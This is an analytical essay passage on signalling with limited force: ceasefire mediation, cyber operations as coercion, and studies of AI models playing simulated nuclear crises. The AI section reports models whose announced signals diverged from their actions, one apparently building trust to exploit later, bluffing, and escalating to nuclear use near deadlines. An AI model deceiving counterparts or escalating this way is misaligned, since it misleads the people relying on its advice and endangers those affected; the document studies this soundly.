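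A mediator can let each side accept a ceasefire without appearing to give in to the other. Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as India's proposal, which would have fitted India's public promise to stop if Pakistan did. Such ambiguity makes agreement easier but leads to disputes later. Rubio announced talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", and India quickly denied having agreed to them. Mediators are also unreliable. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but a day later, after new intelligence had alarmed Washington, he spoke to Modi by phone. Governments that escalate because they expect the United States to rescue them are relying on that kind of change of mind.

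One advantage of public target lists is that outsiders can check them. After the ceasefire, India released satellite images of nine of the 11 sites it said it had struck on the last night, and commercial images confirmed most of the airbase attacks. Such a list can refute rumours, such as the one that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, but it gives no information about future targets.

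Two sides can limit where the next missile lands by agreeing on a list of places to spare. In 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Some of McClafferty's interviewees credit the agreement with keeping the 2025 strikes away from those sites. But it does not cover airbases, even those that house nuclear-capable aircraft or are near nuclear command posts, so India could bomb the Nur Khan airbase without breaking it.

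## Cyber operations as signals between states

Governments can also pressure each other through computer networks. In a cyber operation, one state gets into another's computers to spy, interrupt a service, destroy data or, in rare cases, damage machines those computers control. Such an operation may suit a limited message because it can hurt an enemy without killing anyone, but the message gets through only if the enemy notices the attack, knows who carried it out, understands what the attacker wants, and believes that more can follow. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance, all four would happen only about 41 percent of the time.

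### How the message gets lost

When a missile hits an airbase, the target notices at once and can usually tell who fired it. Cyber attackers need secrecy to get into a network and stay there, so a defender may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. According to War on the Rocks, governments often cannot tell whether an intrusion is meant for spying, coercion or an imminent attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a 2020 article, describes how a state could mistake spying for preparation for an attack and strike first, starting a fight that neither side intended.

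Attackers also disguise themselves, for example by working through other people's computers or through hackers they can disown. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, point out that the victim needs time to identify the attacker with confidence, and may then have to reveal secret intelligence to convince its allies or public. An attacker that wants credit can claim it, but then gives up the deniability that made the operation attractive.

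The damage from a cyber operation can be hard to limit. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost them an estimated $10 billion. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that malware meant for conventional forces could accidentally reach systems connected to nuclear weapons. Some attackers do limit the damage. The Stuxnet malware turned up in computers in many countries but destroyed equipment only at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

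A cyber tool may also stop working once the attacker has used it, because the defender can find and close the gap that let the attacker in. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that such capabilities "rarely last 6 months", while a guided bomb may last for 15 years. Suppose B thinks there is a probability b that A can shut down its power grid, which would cause harm H. B therefore expects harm of bH if A attacks. A proves its ability by blacking out one city for an hour, after which B closes the gap with probability f. B now expects harm of (1 − f)H, so the demonstration has strengthened A's threat only if

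1 − f > b.

Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A can get into its grid. If A demonstrates that it can, and this gives B an 80 percent chance of closing the hole A used, A is left with a 20 percent chance of getting in again, so its threat is a third weaker than before. A missile test usually does little to help an opponent stop the missile, which is why it can add to a threat. A's demonstration might still help if it persuaded B that A had other ways into the grid, but A can't prove that without exposing them too.

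Losing a cyber tool that took years to build is a sunk cost, so in theory it should be evidence of a state's resolve. But its adversary has to know what the state gave up. The adversary can count the aircraft lost in a raid, but it may not be able to tell whether an exposed cyber tool was the state's best or one of hundreds.

### Weak weapons and cautious responses

Borghard and Lonergan think cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. A government may not have access to the right target when a crisis begins, and gathering the necessary intelligence can take perhaps 100 times the effort of the attack itself. The damage is also usually modest, and the victim seldom suffers enough to respond with bombs. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, which they attribute to Russia, cut off 225,000 customers for several hours and caused no reported deaths. By comparison, Hurricane Sandy left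 over 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, and about 50 people died because of the longer outages. An attacker may also lose a valuable source of intelligence by carrying out the attack.

These arguments about escalation also apply to coercion. A target has little reason to concede if the threatened attack may not hurt much and the attacker may be unable to repeat it. Borghard and Lonergan had already addressed coercion directly in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017).

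Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano see an advantage in the same weakness. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), they argue that cyber operations offer governments an "offramp", a way to respond to a provocation without using armed force. In one of their examples, Russia responded to Turkey's 2015 shooting down of a Russian jet with economic threats and attacks that overloaded Turkish computer systems.

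Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied whether the American public sees a threshold between cyberattacks and other attacks. They write in Good Authority that they gave almost 1,100 Americans a description of an attack on critical infrastructure, varying both the severity of its effects and whether it was a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that people were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. This matters for limited force because it suggests that the means of an attack can mark a threshold even when the damage is identical.

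Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally favoured answering a cyberattack in kind but wanted a harsher response as damage and deaths increased.

The two camps partly agree about coercion. Jensen and Valeriano call cyber options "weak instruments of coercion", and in an earlier study for the Cato Institute, quoted by the Washington Post, they wrote that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". Kreps and Schneider were more hopeful about American cyberattacks, provided that the attacks disabled the adversary's equipment and were not just meant to scare the adversary, a preference for what Schelling called brute force. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a government signals anything to its enemy by choosing a cyber operation over an air strike.

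### What the data and the games show

Valeriano, Jensen, Ryan Maness and others have compiled a dataset of publicly reported cyber operations between rival states. In the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, they report 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Spying accounts for 61 percent, simple disruption for 28 percent and more serious damage for 10.7 percent. They rate severity on a scale that ends at 10, for an attack that directly causes mass death. Only a few incidents were rated five or six, and none higher.

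The target made a concession in 2.8 percent of the 433 incidents, down from 4.5 percent of the 266 in an earlier version of the data. Both figures amount to about 12 concessions, so the 167 added incidents apparently included none. Spies usually want to go unnoticed, so counting their operations as failed coercion would be unfair. Even if all 12 concessions followed disruptive or damaging operations, the rate for those operations would be only about 7 percent, compared with the 35 percent that Biddle cites for compellence in general. Many disruptive attacks come with no demand, which lowers the rate, and a government that secretly gave in would not appear in the data.

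Jensen and Valeriano also surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019. Participants advised the fictional state of Green in a crisis with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether Green could respond with one.

| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
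|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| Russia | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Israel | 47% | 47% | 6% |

The study concludes that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory. It also reports that Americans were less likely to choose a show of military force when they had cyber options, which would support the idea that these options offer an offramp from escalation. Among respondents in the three countries who wanted a proportional response, 37 percent chose a show of force when they had no cyber options and 24 percent when they did. But the share choosing targeted sanctions also fell from 37 to 24 percent. People may simply have spread their choices over a longer list, in which case the survey does not show that cyber options replace force in particular. Russians chose to de-escalate somewhat more often with cyber options (53 percent against 49), a difference small enough to be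 chance.

Respondents in smaller studies were also cautious. In a survey of 800 people reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted offensive cyber action.

War games involve people with more relevant experience. Schneider studied American games held between 2011 and 2016 and found that officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, because they worried about nuclear escalation. This is nearly the opposite of the offramp idea, in which a government uses a cyber operation to avoid bombing. In slides from a later presentation, Schneider (2018) said that war games had produced no evidence that cyber operations were an effective signal. Players found it hard to connect an action with its effect, and the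 signals resembled cheap talk.

### The drone crisis of June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved an air strike in response but called it off the same day because killing Iranians would not be "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (Iran Times, 2019). He let a cyberattack go ahead.

The public learned about the 2019 US cyber strike on Iran from anonymous officials, who gave different accounts of the target. Axios (2019) relayed early reports that Cyber Command had disabled computers controlling Iranian rocket and missile launchers. Two months later, Nakishima and Sonne (2019), in *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran*, reported that the strike had knocked out a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to choose oil tankers to attack. Iranian officials said the attack had failed, according to the Council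 on Foreign Relations' *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019). The US government had not publicly acknowledged the strike by September.

Iran evidently knew about the attack and, because of the leaks, who was behind it. It would also have known better than reporters which of its computers had stopped working. The United States' aim was less clear because it made no public demand alongside the operation. In a New York Times article carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, an official said that such operations were calibrated to stay well below the threshold of war. In *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) saw the choice of a cyber operation as a way for Trump to signal restraint without backing down completely.

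But most of the evidence of restraint came from the cancelled air strike. Trump had aircraft ready to bomb and publicly explained why he stopped them. If Iran had learned only that a database had failed, it could not have told whether Washington was holding back or had no stronger option. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* similarly notes, about a later crisis, that cyber operations help states avoid escalation especially when they accompany other signals.

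Iran's behaviour afterwards doesn't show that the operation coerced it either. According to Security Affairs' *US cyberattack temporarily paralyzed the ability of Iran to target oil tankers*, the Guards did not target American tankers between the operation and late August, though they seized a British one after the detention of an Iranian vessel. Iran was still trying to recover the database. It may have left American tankers alone because it feared another attack, or because it had temporarily lost the means of choosing targets.

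### Burning $90 million

On 17 June 2025, during the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran, hackers took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Weiss (2025), in *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*, reports that a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility. The analytics firm Elliptic found that the hackers had sent the money to addresses made from long strings of text, for which nobody could feasibly hold the keys. Elliptic concluded that the group had destroyed the money to send Nobitex a political message, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Nobitex also said the attackers had destroyed the assets, which it valued at about $100 million, according to ChainCatcher.

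The attack meets more of the conditions for a signal than most cyber operations do. The victim could hardly overlook it, and a group claimed it and threatened to release the exchange's internal data within 24 hours. The group also described the assets as tools for evading sanctions, which made its complaint fairly clear.

Destroying the stolen $90 million is good evidence that the attackers were not ordinary thieves, who would have kept it. A claim of responsibility alone could not have shown this. The destruction is much weaker evidence of a government's resolve. If a state was behind the group, it gave up only money that it had just stolen and had not been counting on. A state that cared little about the war could have done the same.

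It is also unclear whose message this was. Weiss describes the group as pro-Israel, which leaves open whether the Israeli government directed it. In its announcement, the group did not tell Iran how to prevent another attack, except perhaps by no longer using Nobitex to avoid sanctions.

### Cyber operations in the 2026 war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, cyber operations mostly supported the bombing. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said on 2 March that Cyber Command had been among the "first-movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks. This was brute force rather than signalling, because an attacker who disables a radar minutes before an air raid is not waiting to see whether the enemy will concede.

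Al Jazeera's Arabic service argued in March that Washington had deliberately revealed its cyber capabilities before the war as a signal. It noted that the cyber side of the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had stayed secret for eight months. Reports also appeared in January 2026 that Pentagon planners had offered Trump cyber operations as an option against Iran. But part of Al Jazeera's evidence is an analysis of likely targets by RUSI, a British research institute that was not speaking for the US government. If Washington did intend a warning, it gave up little by talking about a past operation, and the warning did not produce an agreement that averted the war.

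Iranian hackers retaliated against American companies and public services. On 11 March a group called Handala erased nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan, and emergency crews across Maryland lost a system for sending heart readings to hospitals. Other attacks forced some oil, gas and water sites to switch to manual operation. The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* describes Handala in one place as a front for hackers sponsored by the Revolutionary Guards and in another as a front for hackers tied to the intelligence ministry. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to make concessions, because an order from one organization might not stop hackers working for the other.

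American officials did not expect Iran's cyberattacks to end with the fighting. One official called cyber operations "definitely part of warfare that keeps going" in June, after a preliminary peace deal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*). If Iran's hackers will continue whatever the United States does, the United States gains nothing in cyberspace by making concessions.

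Iran sent its clearest message in August, when it warned of hacking and worldwide internet cuts if American strikes resumed. The warning followed attacks on American water systems, according to Combs (2026), in *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*. This time there was a known sender, an explicit condition and a recent demonstration. The threat may have made Washington more cautious for a time, but the United States still bombed Qeshm in November, after Iran had stepped up its attacks on ships.

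Americans might not recognize such retaliation if it came, whereas Iran's missile attacks on American bases were unmistakable. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said Iran had attacked American infrastructure since the start of the war, but did not link Iran to a series of major technological outages.

### Chosen restraint or limited tools

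States have done far less damage to each other in cyberspace than many officials feared. Michael Fischerkeller, an American defence analyst, explains this as tacit bargaining. As Lonergan (2022) describes his argument, rivals in constant contact gradually learn what each will tolerate and settle into an "agreed competition". Borghard and Lonergan instead emphasize the limits of cyber tools. A government may also leave a network running because it would rather keep reading its enemy's messages.

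The 2026 war offers a rough test. If a tacit bargain had been the main restraint on Iran's cyberattacks, they should have become much more destructive once the United States was bombing Iran and had killed its leader. They did become more disruptive, so Iran had probably been holding something back. But no publicly known Iranian cyberattack did nearly as much damage as Iran's missiles and drones, which better fits the explanation that its cyber tools were limited.

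In war games, officials hesitated to use cyber weapons they had been given, which suggests that some restraint is a choice. But their fear of escalation is enough to explain their hesitation, and they would have had the same fear even if the enemy had never noticed their restraint.

An enemy usually can't notice restraint in cyber operations. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A can black out its power grid, and that A, if able, would still refrain in 80 percent of crises. If a crisis passes without a blackout, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A has this ability to 44 percent. A may have deliberately spared the grid, but B is now slightly more inclined to think that A could not black it out. In Korea, by contrast, China could see both the American bombers and the Manchurian bases they left alone.

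Most restraint in cyberspace therefore seems to come from weak tools, the value of spying and fear of the consequences. This restraint can keep a conflict limited without working as a signal. A cyber operation can still contribute to a signal, as in June 2019, when Trump openly gave up a more violent option that Iran knew he had.

The restraint seen so far may also be a poor guide to a serious crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can release pressure when relations are fairly calm but can spark a larger conflict when relations are tense. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, Fischerkeller himself warns against counting on offramps, because no two nuclear-armed states of similar strength have yet used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. If the restraint so far is mostly due to the limits of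 cyber tools, governments with better tools may show less of it.

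## How AI models use and read force in simulated crises

Outsiders can rarely tell what a government meant by a limited strike or how its enemy interpreted it. Simulated crises between AI models leave a fuller record, because researchers can make each player write down its forecast, intentions and reasons every turn. The players are large language models, programs like ChatGPT that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. The reasons they write may not be what caused their choices, and they lose nothing real if a simulated war destroys their cities. But armed forces already use such models for analysis and planning, so it matters how the models handle threats and limits.

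### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had the larger army. Across seven scenarios, the states competed over stakes such as mineral deposits or the survival of a government.

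On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then issued a signal stating what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. It chose from 30 descriptions adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each description a value between −95 and 1000 but did not show these values to the models. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn. A signal therefore could not influence the opponent's move on the turn it described, but it could build or damage the sender's reputation.

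Payne also added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The game told only that model that the change was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action close to the signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
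| Action well above the signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action well below the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Wins and losses against other models, no deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses against other models, with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |

Claude's signals became less reliable as the stakes rose. At values below 200, a range that covers conventional war and the first nuclear alerts, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. It went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 percent of the time above 500. Payne thinks Claude was building trust at low stakes to exploit it later.

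The scoring exaggerates this pattern. Payne counted an action as matching if it fell within 50 points of the signal, so a model that announced border raids (50) and launched strikes deep into enemy territory (90) counted as honest. Higher on the scale, neighbouring options are usually at least 100 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal counted as a mismatch. But some of Claude's gaps were far too large for the scoring to explain. In one game it announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy the enemy's cities (850).

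### Restraint until the deadline

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did so. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of these games against other models. It also made 241 conditional threats across the tournament, compared with Claude's 34. It often failed to carry them out, and Claude described it as a systematic bluffer.

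GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In a 15-turn contest over minerals, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The theory of self-enforcing limits predicts such escalation when both sides know which turn is the last.

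GPT-5.2's opponents were too complacent. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and interpreted an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The games with deadlines included those in which a model faced a coup or an imminent nuclear attack. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario that had no enforced deadline. That supports the deadline explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

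### A limited strike that became general war

GPT-5.2 played a 20-turn game against Gemini in which losing meant the overthrow of its government. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional offensive. Gemini noted the mismatch and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 instead chose several low-yield nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Its signal that turn was honest, because it announced the same level of attack that it chose.

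The accident rule then moved the attack up three steps, the largest jump it allowed, to a nuclear strike on Gemini's capital and population centres. If the three sizes of jump were equally likely, the chance of this was at most 5 percent. In a second game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one step below general war, and an accident again raised its choice to general war. Only Gemini ever chose general war deliberately, though some of the paper's footnotes wrongly say that GPT-5.2 did too.

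Colby's argument for limited nuclear options depends on the enemy recognizing the limits. GPT-5.2 planned limits, but the attack that reached Gemini did not have them. The record also showed an announced value of 725 followed by an action of 1000, which would have made an honest signaller look dishonest.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86 percent. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly presented this figure as the share of games in which models chose to go beyond their own reasoning. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the game prompted models to consider doing so. Opponents attributed the accidents to aggression or unreliability. An admission might not have helped, because a model that had escalated on purpose could have made the same claim. Gemini planned to exploit one of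 its accidents, which it thought had made it look more reckless than it was.

### Why no model made a concession

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but in about 650 choices, none picked any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times.

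Payne calls this result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the game's rules make it less puzzling. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side that gained enough territory won outright, and if nobody had won by the last turn, territory decided the winner. The game had nothing like Fearon's bargaining range, because any territory one side gained was lost by the other and the sides could not end the game by agreeing to divide it. A model that proposed a ceasefire would have lost ground to an opponent that kept fighting.

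The scenarios also discouraged backing down or hesitating. One included a warning that the player would lose its allies if it backed down, and another included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The models were not shown the values of the actions, but they could see the territory change hands.

These rules also affect what the games show about coercion. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. For tactical nuclear use or anything higher, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But an opponent had little reason to comply even if it believed the threat, because it would lose territory and had no assurance that the pressure would stop. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

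When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet nuclear use began on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were also highly credible, but neither went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. Credibility therefore did little to limit escalation unless the players were credible about stopping as well as escalating, though one game of each kind is weak evidence.

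### What the 95 percent figure counts

Much of the coverage summed up the study with the figure 95 percent but disagreed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for threats in the headline, then quoted Payne using it for tactical nuclear use. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported it both as the share of scenarios in which models launched nuclear strikes and as the share with nuclear signaling.

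The confusion starts in the paper, which gives 95 percent both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. Its tables support the figure for signaling. Each of the 21 games had two players, and players reached nuclear signaling in 41 of the 42 cases. Both sides therefore did so in 20 games, or 95 percent.

The second figure, 95 percent, is possible, but the tables do not establish it. Claude reached the tactical threshold in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent, for a total of 32 crossings in 42 chances. Those crossings could be spread over as few as 16 games or as many as 20. The 95 percent figure is correct only if they occurred in 20 games, with at least one crossing in every game except the one GPT-5.2 played against itself.

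"Tactical use" is also a loose label for this threshold, which covers everything valued at 450 or above. That includes threats to destroy cities, which involve no explosion. The count also includes accidents, since the same table shows that GPT-5.2 reached general war in 14 percent of its games without ever choosing it.

Even if the 95 percent figure is right, models crossed this threshold on few of their turns. An appendix lists 28 choices of 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Adding every player's last move, regardless of its value, would bring the total to only 70, or about 11 percent of all choices.

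### Models, people and the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that a game between models is not really a war game, because war games exist to study human judgment under pressure and a game without people can only provide evidence about models. They also expect models to escalate because of their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including those of Schelling and Kahn, are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

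The first objection is right about human leaders, since Payne's tournament had no human players and cannot show how a president would have behaved. The objection also weakens his claim that the games support Schelling, Kahn and Jervis, because models trained on these authors' work may be imitating them. But the games still show how the models behave, which a government needs to know before it lets one advise a commander. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly argues that the proper use of open-ended war games for now is to stress-test such models. He thinks no game run with them should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit.

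The explanation based on training texts is plausible but incomplete. GPT-5.2 presumably learned from much of the same literature as Claude, yet it held back until it faced a deadline. Payne suspects that its restraint came from a later stage of training, in which the developer rewards the model for answers that people prefer, but he cannot test this without access to OpenAI's training details. Panda and Reddie say he blames this training for escalation, which is nearly the opposite of what he proposes.

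The design of the game may matter more than either kind of training. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players could make any move and had no assigned goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. When that side instead received the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

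League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. If the goals are the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because a government that used an AI agent in a crisis would probably give it a goal.

### Making models escalate less

Concern that models escalate crises predates Payne's study. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight countries in a simulated two-week crisis, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. The most prone was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human ratings. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the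 researchers described the scenario. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Adding a short instruction to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

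These results show that a user can easily change a model's behaviour, but not whether the calmer model served its country well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. The same model also played all eight countries with the same instructions, so a restrained country never faced an opponent that had learned to exploit it, whereas GPT-5.2 faced such an opponent in Payne's tournament.

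A newer test covers more models but uses single questions instead of a game. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published in December with CSIS, collected about 380,000 answers from eight leading models to 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. When asked how far to escalate, the models recommended an escalatory nuclear option between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Adding sentences that increased pressure for a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

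Those rates can't be compared directly with Payne's 95 percent, because they are percentages of answers and his is a percentage of whole games. If a model had an 8 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on each of 15 turns, it would do so at least once in 71 percent of games. With a 23 percent chance per turn, it would do so in 98 percent of games. The weak effect of pressure is harder to reconcile with GPT-5.2's reversal, although a sentence in a question is much milder pressure than a deadline that ends the game.

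In the Scale AI test, models also gave the same answer five times in a row to only 43 percent of escalation questions, on average. A government that relied on such a model might send a different signal depending on when it asked. Models chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent).

### How people read force from a machine

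In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform inside Norway's economic zone near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that when Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned some oil exports and staged film of the boarding. It kept the pressure below open conflict and never made a direct nuclear threat.

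This restraint is weak evidence of how the model would act by default, because the organizers' instructions penalized escalation. The players' reactions are more informative. They found ChatGPT's moves coherent enough to divide the allies but had trouble working out its goals, and some thought it kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. That impression would undermine coercion, even if each move was carefully limited.

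Other experiments have tested whether people respond differently when a machine replaces a person. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) put national security professionals through simulated crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone. President Trump gave a similar reason for calling off an air strike on Iran in June 2019, saying that the aircraft Iran had shot down was unmanned. Drones can therefore make a clash easier to contain, but a government that risks only a drone gives weaker evidence of its resolve.

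In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and members of the public about nuclear threats in a crisis. They found that an automated launch system could make a threat more credible than one that left the decision to a human. Automating the launch is an extreme way of tying one's hands, because the leader can no longer back down.

Such a system would be much less convincing as a promise to stop. An opponent that gave way would still have to worry that a false alarm or a fault could set the system off, much as an accident changed GPT-5.2's limited strike. The opponent might not feel much safer after complying unless it could check what would trigger the system and what would hold it back.

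## Whether AI agents can prove that they will limit their force

A verified limit is a bound on an agent's use of force that the opponent can check for itself. Governments can offer few such limits, because they can show where their armies are but not what their leaders will decide next week. An AI agent might do better, because its opponent may be able to examine its program. An agent that could prove both when it would strike and when it would stop would show both resolve and restraint, which a single strike rarely does.

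### A ceiling and a policy

A verified limit can be a ceiling or a policy. A ceiling caps the harm the agent will do, no matter what the opponent does. A policy specifies how the agent will respond to each choice the opponent might make.

Suppose that A's agent makes a demand, and that B would lose 3 by complying. If B verifies a ceiling of 2 on all the harm the agent will ever do to it, B will refuse, because it would lose at most 2 by refusing. No strike within the ceiling can change this. Suppose instead that B verifies a policy under which the agent will stop if B complies, and will otherwise do harm of 5 with probability p. B then loses an average of 5p by refusing, so it complies if p exceeds 0.6.

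A higher ceiling would not be enough without a policy, because B responds to how much more harm it expects from refusing than from complying. If a fault has probability e of setting off the attack even after B complies, p has to exceed 0.6 + e.

Ceilings can still help to keep a war limited. In the earlier example, a government would lose 10 by hitting back at once, or 30 by waiting if a larger attack followed. If a verified ceiling limited the loss from an attack to 8, waiting would be the better choice however suspicious the government was.

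A policy also binds A's government after B has refused, because the agent will do the harm even if the government gains nothing by it. If A has misjudged B, and B would really lose 4 by complying, a policy with p at 0.7 won't make B comply. The agent will then attack 70 percent of the time for nothing.

### Programs that read each other

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitments to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a player must "commit himself to a conditional choice". Schelling's players had trouble getting anyone to believe their commitments. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit computer programs that act for them and can read each other's source code. He called a stable pair of these programs a program equilibrium.

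His best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two states must each decide once whether to attack. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) recounts the solution, in which each state submits a program to decide for it. The program holds back if the other's source code is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise. If both states submit this program, each gets 3. If one state submits anything else, it gets at most 1, because the other's program attacks it.

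This solution is fragile, since two states that wrote the same rule in slightly different code would fight. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. With a small probability, it cooperates without checking anything. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. Without that small probability, each program would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. Against a program that always attacks, Oesterheld's program will still hold back 5 percent of the time, but the attacker's average payoff is only 1.2.

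### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

Tennenholtz's players have no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton add it to the game because, as Fearon had argued, it can lead to war. In their example, country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 doesn't know which. Suppose country 1 would gain 5 by attacking the right place and lose 8 by attacking the wrong one. It would lose 1.5 on average by guessing, so it attacks neither.

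Inspectors could confirm that country 2 is strong, but they would also find its weak point, so a strong country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and they go to war.

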